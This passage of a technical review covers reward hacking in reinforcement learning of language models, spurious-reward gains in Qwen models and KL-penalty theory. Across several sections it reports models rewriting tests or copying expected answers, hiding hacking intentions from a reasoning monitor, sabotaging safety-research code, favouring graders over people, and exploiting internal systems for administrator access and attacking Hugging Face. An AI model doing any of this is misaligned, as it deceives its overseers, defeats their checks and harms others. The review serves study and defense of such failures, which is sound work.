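Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO to train eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their published settings list no KL coefficient, so it is unclear whether they used a KL penalty. Only two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, while the other six got better at the game.

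After training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time. It altered the problem rather than the test. When it couldn't make 57 from the numbers above, it changed the target to 175 and submitted an expression that equals 175.

### How a few bad examples spread the habit

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on responses from a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues did this with about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping the 15,599 that passed the visible test. Filtering on test results is common, but o4-mini sometimes altered the test when it could not solve a problem, and those responses also passed. They made up 1.2% of the fine-tuning data, or about 190 examples.

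The researchers gave this data to the six models that had not learned to hack, then trained them with reinforcement learning as before. All six started with hacking rates near zero. Gupta and Joshi count two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, as having collapsed into hacking. At their peak, these two hacked in 80% to 90% of responses, while their true reward fell. Two smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did.

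To test whether the bad examples caused the hacking, Khalifa and colleagues removed them, about 190 in total, and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model now learned the game and hacking stayed near zero, whereas the model trained with those examples had altered the test almost every time. The true reward rose to about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried.

The share of bad examples seems to matter more than the number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after the original fine-tuning. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it on only 2,000 examples, 100 of them hacks, it eventually hacked about 80% of the time. But this version had also seen far fewer honest solutions, so it may have been worse at the game and had more to gain from hacking.

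Every run used the same harness. Fine-tuning made the models slightly more likely to try altering the test, and reinforcement learning caused the rest of the increase.

The trained models also cheated on other coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave them problems from HumanEval and LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. They used GPT-5 nano to check solutions that passed the visible tests for cheating, such as copying the expected answers into the program. On HumanEval, the cheating rate rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterward for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Rates on the harder LeetCode problems were 10% to 14%.

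The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had learned to alter the test in the number game but copied answers on HumanEval, so it had learned something more general than one way of cheating. The cheating rates are approximate because the judge's agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to good. When the researchers reduced the reward for detected hacks in the number game, the same model's cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%, which supports the link with training.

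### Hacking when honest reward is scarce

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed the change from honest attempts to hacking step by step. They trained two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could alter the code that ran the tests, but the prompt never asked them to. Training used a weak KL penalty, with β at 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*.

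Training went through three phases:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, many responses altered the tests, but most earned nothing. The altered tests still checked the program's output, and the program still got it wrong.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly went back to solving the problems, but rarely succeeded.
- After about step 25, they returned to altering the tests, now in a way that always passed. This soon became their main strategy.

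Both models followed this pattern in all five repeated runs.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because legitimate solutions earned too little reward. They first tested this with easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these without hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking.

In a second, cleaner test, Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could count toward each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. The harness was equally easy to alter in every run, so the difference came from how much reward was available for correct responses.

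GRPO probably makes this worse. On a hard problem, the first successful hack may be the only accepted response in its group, which would give it a very large advantage. In Helff and colleagues' logic task, most shortcuts also appeared on the harder problems.

The table shows how the trained models performed. Wu and Tang measured hacking while the models could still alter the tests, and pass@1 with the tests locked.

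| Model | Hacking rate after training with alterable tests | LeetCode pass@1, trained with locked tests | LeetCode pass@1, trained with alterable tests | HumanEval pass@1, trained with locked tests | HumanEval pass@1, trained with alterable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 15.2% | 1.2% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 48.7% | 43.2% |

The models trained with tests they could alter did much worse on LeetCode, the source of their training problems. The smaller gap on HumanEval suggests that they could still program but had largely stopped attempting solutions to problems like those in training.

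The weak KL penalty did not prevent hacking. Wu and Tang did not compare it with a stronger penalty or with none, so their results don't show whether it slowed hacking.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,461 hard competition problems. In some runs, the prompt described ways to cheat the test harness. In others, the models had already learned about the test environment from documents. All four models learned to hack in both settings.

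When the prompt described the cheats, the share of programs that passed the harness rose while the share that passed a stricter check stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but did not stop it. All four models had information about the flaws in advance and could rarely solve the problems, which may explain why cheating was more widespread than in the number game.

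### What developers have seen in their own training

The experimenters in these studies deliberately left their test harnesses open to cheating. A developer can often lock the test files, which Wu and Tang say is generally simpler than their proposed remedy. But NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking while training frontier models for software work.

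*LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before the system's developers added defenses. Agents also read the project's version history, where they might find the solution, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. The developers now withhold the tests until grading and undo any changes an agent has made to them.

In 2.5% of cases, that system's grading software mistakenly applied the reference solution, so the reward did not depend on what the agent had written. An error like this can't teach a model to cheat, because every response earns the same reward, but it inflates the training reward.

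OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes test hacking by one of the company's reasoning models. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the model had access to both the code and the tests, and learned to alter the tests. It sometimes stated its plan in its written reasoning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints a passage in which the model concludes "Let's hack" after working out how to pass without doing the task.

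Openness like this lets a second model catch hacks by reading the reasoning. But when OpenAI made such a monitor part of the reward, the model could learn to hide its intentions and keep hacking. The monitor had become part of the verifier, and it added false positives of its own by accepting responses that hacked the tests but looked honest.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in documents or in the prompt, and then trained it on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. According to Rogero and Khalifa and colleagues, it deceived people, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex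 tasks.

A more successful remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. Researchers don't fully understand why it works. One explanation is that the model is then following instructions when it hacks, so training doesn't reward it for disobeying.

When Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation prompting in the number game, two models altered the test in nearly every training response but almost never did so when the prompt no longer permitted it. The method also slowed learning. True reward fell early in training and only partly recovered in the one model for which they tracked it.

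The Anthropic results mean that an exploitable verifier can do harm beyond lowering coding scores. They probably apply less to weak tests like Zhang's, where the wrong programs looked like honest mistakes, but Zhang did not test for wider misbehavior.

Training may also make models more inclined to satisfy the grader in general. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, taught OpenAI's o3 that the people it worked for wanted one thing and the grader rewarded another. The further o3 was through its training, the more it favored the grader.

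The harness can also include much more than test files, and locking those files would not have prevented the incidents Rogero describes. According to Rogero, OpenAI models in 2026 exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI revoked their access, patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to use the system. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to gain an advantage in an evaluation.

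### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Part of it measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

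These rates describe finished agents, not what happened during their training. A developer might get a low rate by using harnesses that models can't exploit, or by training a model out of a habit it had already learned. The rates also don't show whether the developer used a KL penalty.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a similar measure called CheatBench in October 2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists Claude Opus 5.5 as the most honest model, with a cheating rate of 11%. That is almost three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. Muse Spark 1.3 was next best at 39%, and Grok was at 78%.

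Even the lowest of these rates, 0.8%, would matter in training, because a training step the size of *DAPO*'s would contain about 65 attempts to cheat.

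## Why do random and incorrect rewards improve some Qwen models?

Random and incorrect rewards can raise a model's test score by bringing out abilities it already has, such as using a helpful method or recalling answers it has seen before. In the best-known case, the prompt also gave a Qwen math model an unusually low starting score. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards, which contain no information about the correct answer, would make useful behavior more likely.

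### One model, five rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics, on the DeepScaleR problems. They used GRPO and changed only the reward between runs. The untrained model solved 49.4% of MATH-500. The table shows how many percentage points it gained in 300 steps with each reward.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
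|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Giving the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Giving the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Giving that most common answer, using only questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything in an answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding responses at random produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, though more slowly than the other rewards. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 all eventually added 15 to 20 points. Each step used 1,024 responses, so at 0.001 only about one response per step was rewarded. At a probability of zero, the model didn't change, because every advantage was zero.

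Other models gained much less. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the coin toss, which helped less reliably. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with spurious rewards.

The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, while rewarding correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data cutoff, rewards not based on the correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

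None of these runs used a KL penalty. Shao and colleagues left it out because they followed Liu and colleagues in treating distribution shift as a lesser concern with verifiable rewards, and because they wanted to keep the comparison simple. The first reason doesn't apply to random rewards, which are equally uninformative however far the model moves from its starting point.

The first version of Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, suggested that ratio clipping might explain the gains from random rewards but left the mechanism to future work. The February 2026 revision and the ICML 2026 abstract both present clipping as the explanation.

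### Writing code without running it

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers math questions by writing Python, although it cannot run the code. It makes up the output instead, sometimes to many decimal places. When Shao and colleagues asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13.

Before training, 65% of the model's responses to MATH-500 contained Python. Of those, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% instead, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With most of the rewards, the share of responses containing Python reached about 90% within 15 steps. It rose more slowly with the coin-toss reward, eventually reaching 95.6%. Correct rewards also raised the share at first, but it fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

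To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the model start every response with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points.

They also rewarded every response that contained the word "python", right or wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B soon wrote Python in over 99% of its responses, and its accuracy rose. The same rule destroyed two models' arithmetic in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Their conditional advantage explains the difference, since responses with Python were better than average in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but worse than average in the arithmetic task.

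The habit of writing code also helps to explain why other models did not benefit. Most of the Llama and OLMo models never wrote code. One OLMo2 variant wrote it in 98% of its responses, but reinforcing that habit would lower its accuracy, because only 21.0% of those responses were correct, compared with 40.0% of its responses in words.

But writing code more often accounts for only part of the gain. If responses with and without Python had each kept their original accuracy, raising the Python share from 65% to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, less than half of the gain from the coin-toss reward. When Shao and colleagues gave the incorrect-label reward only to responses without Python, the model still made its full gain on MATH-500, though it gained less on harder tests. The model also tends to repeat itself, and rewarding responses without repetition improved its score too. Writing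 code is therefore one of several habits that training could have strengthened or weakened.

### Why wrong labels are not noise

A wrong label can still reward useful reasoning. Suppose the correct answer to a counting problem is 37 and the label is 36. A response might set up the problem correctly, carry out nine sound steps, and then miss one case at the end, giving 36. Since all its tokens share one advantage, the reward for that answer also reinforces the nine sound steps. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of their wrong labels were similarly close to the correct answers.

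Wrong labels also reward good formatting, because a response can match a label only if the checker can find an answer in it. At the start of training, the checker could find an answer in only 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses. If the other responses had been correct as often as those with an answer it could find, better formatting alone would have raised the score to about 62.6%, close to the 63.2% the model reached with the format reward.

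The match could be a coincidence. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses without Python, the model stopped improving, which suggests that the gains came from using code rather than from better formatting. However, that rule also discouraged the model from using Python, its more accurate method, and the resulting drop in accuracy could have hidden any benefit from better formatting.

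Some of the supposedly incorrect labels were correct, and when Zhu and Kang removed those, the model did no better than with a format reward. The improvement from incorrect labels is therefore much less puzzling than the improvement from random rewards, because the labels combined some correct answers, some partly correct work and a reward for formatting.

### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

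With a coin toss, the verifier accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, so J is zero. Shao and colleagues show why the average update should then be zero as well. Within a group, GRPO's advantages always add up to zero. Since the coin treats every response alike, each one has the same expected advantage, which must therefore be zero. The advantage A is also independent of the response o, so without clipping the average update is

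$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla \log \pi(o)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(o)\big] = 0$$

where ∇ log π(o) is the change to the model's parameters that makes response o more likely.

If most of a model's responses are correct, then most of the responses that a coin toss rewards are correct, but so are most of the ones it penalizes. These two effects cancel, so the model's accuracy doesn't explain why the coin toss works.

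Random rewards can still change a model even though their average effect is zero. In any one group, the responses that happen to be rewarded might all contain Python, and the update then favors Python. Over a long run, such accidents can move a model some distance in either direction, but chance alone doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B so often improved.

Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, found no such tendency in a simple simulation of GRPO, where coin-toss rewards changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. But the simulation reduces each problem to the chance that the model's most common answer is correct, so it can't represent a habit like writing Python. Any explanation of the Qwen result must involve something the simulation leaves out.

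### How clipping could favor existing habits

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with clipping, which treats rewards and penalties differently. They updated the model eight times on each batch of responses. At the first update, the ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its old one is exactly 1. In later updates, ρ can move outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose ρ has risen above 1.2. If the response won the toss, clipping removes the incentive to raise the token's probability further. If it lost, the penalty still pushes the probability down. Over many tosses, the average push is therefore downward. Below 0.8 the reverse holds, because clipping removes the penalty but leaves the reward. The average push on ρ is

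$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where μ is half the average size of an advantage, or about 0.48 for groups of 16.

The limits affect common and rare tokens differently because, as *DAPO* points out, common tokens can never reach the upper one. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, so the token never gets the downward push, but it does get the upward push if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with an old probability of 0.02 gets the downward push as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Over many batches, common tokens would tend to become more common, and rare ones would become rarer because probabilities add up to 1. If the model's common habits are good, its accuracy would improve.

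Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. They deleted clipping from the code, or changed either of two batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update and ρ stayed at 1. With clipping, random rewards made the model more confident in its tokens, increased its use of Python and raised its accuracy in repeated runs, but without clipping, accuracy did not improve on average.

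The test is not conclusive. The runs with altered batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so the models had less opportunity to change. The runs without clipping varied widely, and some reached high accuracy, so clipping cannot be necessary for every gain.

### Is the effect of clipping large enough?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings, again without a KL penalty, and got the opposite result. Training without clipping often improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and training with clipping sometimes made it worse. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

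They also calculated that the ordinary, unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because it ignores direction. When a coin toss decides the reward, the ordinary part keeps changing direction and averages out to zero, whereas the correction pushes in a constant direction and can matter more over hundreds of steps, even though it is smaller.

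The training runs are the stronger objection, because if models can improve without clipping, something else must be able to cause the gain. Chen and colleagues argue that clipping mainly reduces entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible responses. Entropy fell during training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could still improve when entropy rose, so greater confidence cannot be the full explanation either.

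The benefit also depended on how hard the training problems were. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder than those in DeepScaleR, its accuracy fluctuated and improved little. On hard problems, a model's most common answer is more often wrong, so becoming more confident in it helps less.

The clipping account explains how an uninformative reward could still push training in a consistent direction, and why the outcome would depend on the model's existing habits. It does not explain the gains from training without clipping, and the two teams' results conflict on whether clipping helps.

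### Test problems the model had seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that Qwen2.5 was trained on the test problems. They gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether the models could complete it word for word. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, which is about powers of 2, and solved it correctly. Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question.

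The table shows how often each model completed a problem exactly when given the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen scored only 2.0% on LiveMathBench, a newer test. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, probably with their solutions. That explanation also fits the AIME results from Shao and colleagues, where spurious rewards helped on the 2024 contest but had little effect on the 2025 one.

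Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to see what spurious rewards do when a model hasn't memorized the problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five calculation steps each, and separately on 700 with ten. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which favored wrong answers, quickly ruined its performance.

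The accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers, because the exact answers were long decimals that the model almost never got right. For example, if the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75. Partial credit makes the accurate reward more helpful than an ordinary right-or-wrong one, but it cannot explain why the coin-toss reward failed.

The failure may have another explanation, though. Long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. A model that cannot run its code may gain nothing from writing more of it on such problems. If the model had no useful habit to strengthen, random rewards would not improve its results on them, whether or not memorization mattered elsewhere.

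Wu and colleagues use clipping to link the coin-toss rewards to memory. Because Qwen remembers the MATH-500 solutions, it gives their tokens high probabilities, and clipping tends to raise such probabilities further. In the ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, which gives clipping limits of 0.4 and 0.6. The probability can reach either limit, so clipping doesn't tend to push it up or down. The doubts about clipping also apply to this version of the memory explanation.

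*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. According to a summary by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, that study located the retrieval in the model's middle layers by altering activity inside the model. It also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench, where memory is an unlikely cause, and tentatively attributed them to better formatting or unused ability.

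Qwen's use of code may be hard to separate from its memory of familiar problems. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen only part of a problem, some of its responses included Python. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it was not only reciting answers. But when they retold a problem as a different story, it stopped using code. The wording of a familiar problem may trigger a solution method the model has learned, such as writing code.

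### Do stronger models lose less to bad luck?

Chen and colleagues reject memorization as the main explanation and point to the model's strength. Their evidence includes a Llama model fine-tuned on responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then crashed when the updates became too large. It also improved with clipping. A smaller and weaker Qwen math model gained little, although it too may have seen the test.

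This shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorization. Chen and colleagues note that the Llama model's base and its teacher both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. The evidence from the smaller Qwen model is also disputed, because that model did improve on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiments, after a slow start.

Their theory asks how much of the learning signal a coin toss destroys. In a group of G responses, let n be the number that are correct. With perfect rewards and no division by the standard deviation, the correct responses together receive an advantage of n(1 − n/G). Chen and colleagues define the damage as the difference between this and what the correct responses actually receive. For a fair coin, its average and variance are

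$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

If 8 of 16 responses are correct, the average damage is 4, with a standard deviation of 1. If 14 are correct, the average is 1.75 and the standard deviation 0.66. Chen and colleagues conclude that damage is smaller for stronger models and that these models are more likely to improve. This matches their observation that models starting near 70% accuracy had smoother runs than models starting near 50%.

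But the average damage always equals the total signal that perfect rewards would have given. With 14 correct responses out of 16, perfect rewards give the correct responses 1.75 in total, and the coin toss removes 1.75 on average, leaving an average of zero. The theory explains why strong models are less erratic under random rewards, but it includes no mechanism that would improve them. The formulas are also symmetrical, so the damage is the same with 2 correct responses as with 14.

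### The same coin tosses, different models

Mao and colleagues looked for gains on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which no model could have memorized. They trained versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. Each run lasted 500 steps. The original training had a long first stage, mostly on web text, and a shorter second stage on selected, more task-focused data.

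| Version of OLMo-2-7B | Accuracy at the start | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the first stage | Not stated | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of the first stage | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Early in the second stage | 13.5% | Not stated | 26.8 |

The eight runs behind the average gain of 26.8 points had two very different outcomes. Four reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Given that average, the other four must have finished at around 8% to 17% on average, close to where they started. Results also varied across twelve saved versions from the second stage, where the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

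A low starting score makes an average gain across runs more likely. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but could gain up to 86.5, so a few runs with large gains can outweigh many with losses. Random updates must still be able to reach a good solution, and in earlier versions of the model they apparently could not.

Mao and colleagues then tested the claim that a model's own accuracy determines its response to random rewards. They had the version from the end of the first stage and the one from early in the second each generate a set of responses. They then trained both versions on both sets in 16 paired runs, with identical coin tosses setting the rewards, so any difference between the versions had to come from the model being trained.

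| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Accuracy at the start | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more in both comparisons. Chen and colleagues' damage formula can't explain this, because both versions learned from the same number of wrongly rewarded responses. But the most dramatic figure, 80.0%, comes from a single run that gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 runs in its row must have gained only about 0.4 on average. The last row is better evidence, since its average stays near 12 points even without the best run.

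Picking the most accurate of 16 models also requires an answer key, which brings back the information about correct answers that the coin-toss reward deliberately excludes. The averages don't have this problem.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and finish with a number, the accuracy of one version of OLMo on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The 68.5% is again the best of many runs, in this case 32, but no run without the instruction came close. So random rewards seem to help only when the prompt makes the model attempt the right kind of task. Mao and colleagues also cite Clay and colleagues (2026), who found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when its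 training prompts were math problems but not when they were general conversations.

Mao and colleagues call the property they are measuring reachability. It is the highest expected score J that any allowed training procedure 𝒜 can produce from a starting model θ₀ within a budget B:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Training with random rewards is one such procedure, so its average result is a lower limit. On this account, the later version of OLMo had acquired skills that it did not yet use reliably, and even updates based on random rewards sometimes brought them out.

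The gains on new problems are good evidence that remembered answers cannot explain every case, and the identical coin tosses are good evidence that the starting model matters in ways its responses do not show. But reachability describes how far a model can improve without explaining how. Mao and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, but say the model may simply learn to produce its correct responses more consistently.

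### How much of the gain came from a low starting score?

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect that needs explaining may be smaller than the 21.4-point gain. Shao and colleagues' main experiments used the model's default prompt, which asks it to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. They also tested other prompts on the model before reinforcement learning, including a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text.

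| Prompt | MATH-500 score, no training |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% |
| The label "Math Problem:" | 55.8% |
| A prompt from Sober, an evaluation project | 61.6% |
| A prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 63.2% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% |

With the default prompt, training with coin-toss rewards brought the model to 70.8%, only 2 points above its score with the placeholder text and no training. Training with rewards for correct answers brought it to 78.5%, still a clear improvement. Shao and colleagues note that randomly chosen prompts don't always help, so the placeholder result may be partly luck. But the two ordinary prompts from other projects also beat the default by 12 to 14 points.

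Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with Qwen's chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not learned to use these markers and did much worse with them. Training largely brought it back to the level it could reach without the template, so most of the apparent gain came from adapting to an unfamiliar format rather than from better reasoning.

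Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this criticism of recent reinforcement learning papers in general, starting with *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the scores each paper reported before training with the model developers' official results or with standardized evaluations. They argued that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt or a few worked examples, neither of which requires training.

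The effect also depends on the experimental settings. Chen and colleagues report that in experiments by Oertell and colleagues (2025), random rewards did not consistently improve performance and sometimes reduced it. Oertell and colleagues used different training problems, a learning rate one fifth as high, half the batch size and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. Chen and colleagues also used a different prompt from Shao and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question because the main studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping.

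The explanation that gains come from a low starting score fits Qwen2.5-Math-7B well, especially since changing the prompt raised its score to nearly the same level as training with random rewards did. It fits the new word problems less well, because some OLMo runs gained more than 60 points on them while others with the same prompt and starting model barely changed.

Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as a control. Comparisons of KL penalties need the same control, because a Qwen math model can improve by 20 points even when its reward is unrelated to the answer.

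## What can a KL penalty do, in theory, about a flawed verifier?

In theory, a KL penalty makes both exploits and correct solutions harder to learn the rarer they were in the reference model. It also preserves the reference model's ratio of correct to wrong responses among those the verifier accepts. Preserving this ratio helps when training would otherwise spread an exploit and hurts when training would otherwise remove one. The penalty in standard GRPO differs from the textbook version and does much less to suppress rare exploits.

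### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward r(y) can also be written as β log e^{r(y)/β}. Substituting this and combining the logarithms gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

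The terms in the denominator don't add up to 1 over all responses, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second lowers the objective unless π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

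*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* derives the same formula and points out that multiplying the reward and β by the same number changes nothing.

Under this 2026 paper's rule, a value of β means little unless you know the size of the reward. The examples below use a reward of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones.

With those rewards, the penalized optimum raises the odds of every accepted response against every rejected one by a factor of e^{1/β}. The factor is 2.7 when β is 1, about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and about 72 billion when β is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

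### What the penalty keeps fixed

Now divide the reference model's responses into three groups. Let t be the probability of a response that is correct and accepted, and f the probability of one that is wrong and accepted. The verifier rejects the rest. Under the best policy, the first two probabilities become

$$t^* = \frac{t\,e^{1/\beta}}{(t+f)\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - t - f}, \qquad f^* = \frac{f\,e^{1/\beta}}{(t+f)\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - t - f}$$

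Dividing one by the other gives f*/t* = f/t. The penalty's strength, β, determines how much probability moves from rejected responses to accepted ones, but it doesn't change the ratio of wrong to correct responses among those accepted.

Without the KL penalty, a policy that always solves the problem and one that always uses an exploit both get an average reward of 1, so the objective doesn't favor any particular mix of the two. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes this objective as flat across all policies that the verifier always accepts. A KL penalty, however small, breaks the tie. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its rejected responses filtered out, which is the always-accepted policy closest to the reference model.

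When the objective doesn't favor one kind of accepted response over another, the training process determines the mix. In the earlier Python example, 18% of the model's responses were correct solutions worked by hand and 10% were wrong but accepted code, so t is 0.18 and f is 0.10. Keeping only the accepted responses would give an accuracy of 0.18/0.28, or 64%, but training without a penalty can lead the model to answer almost entirely in code.

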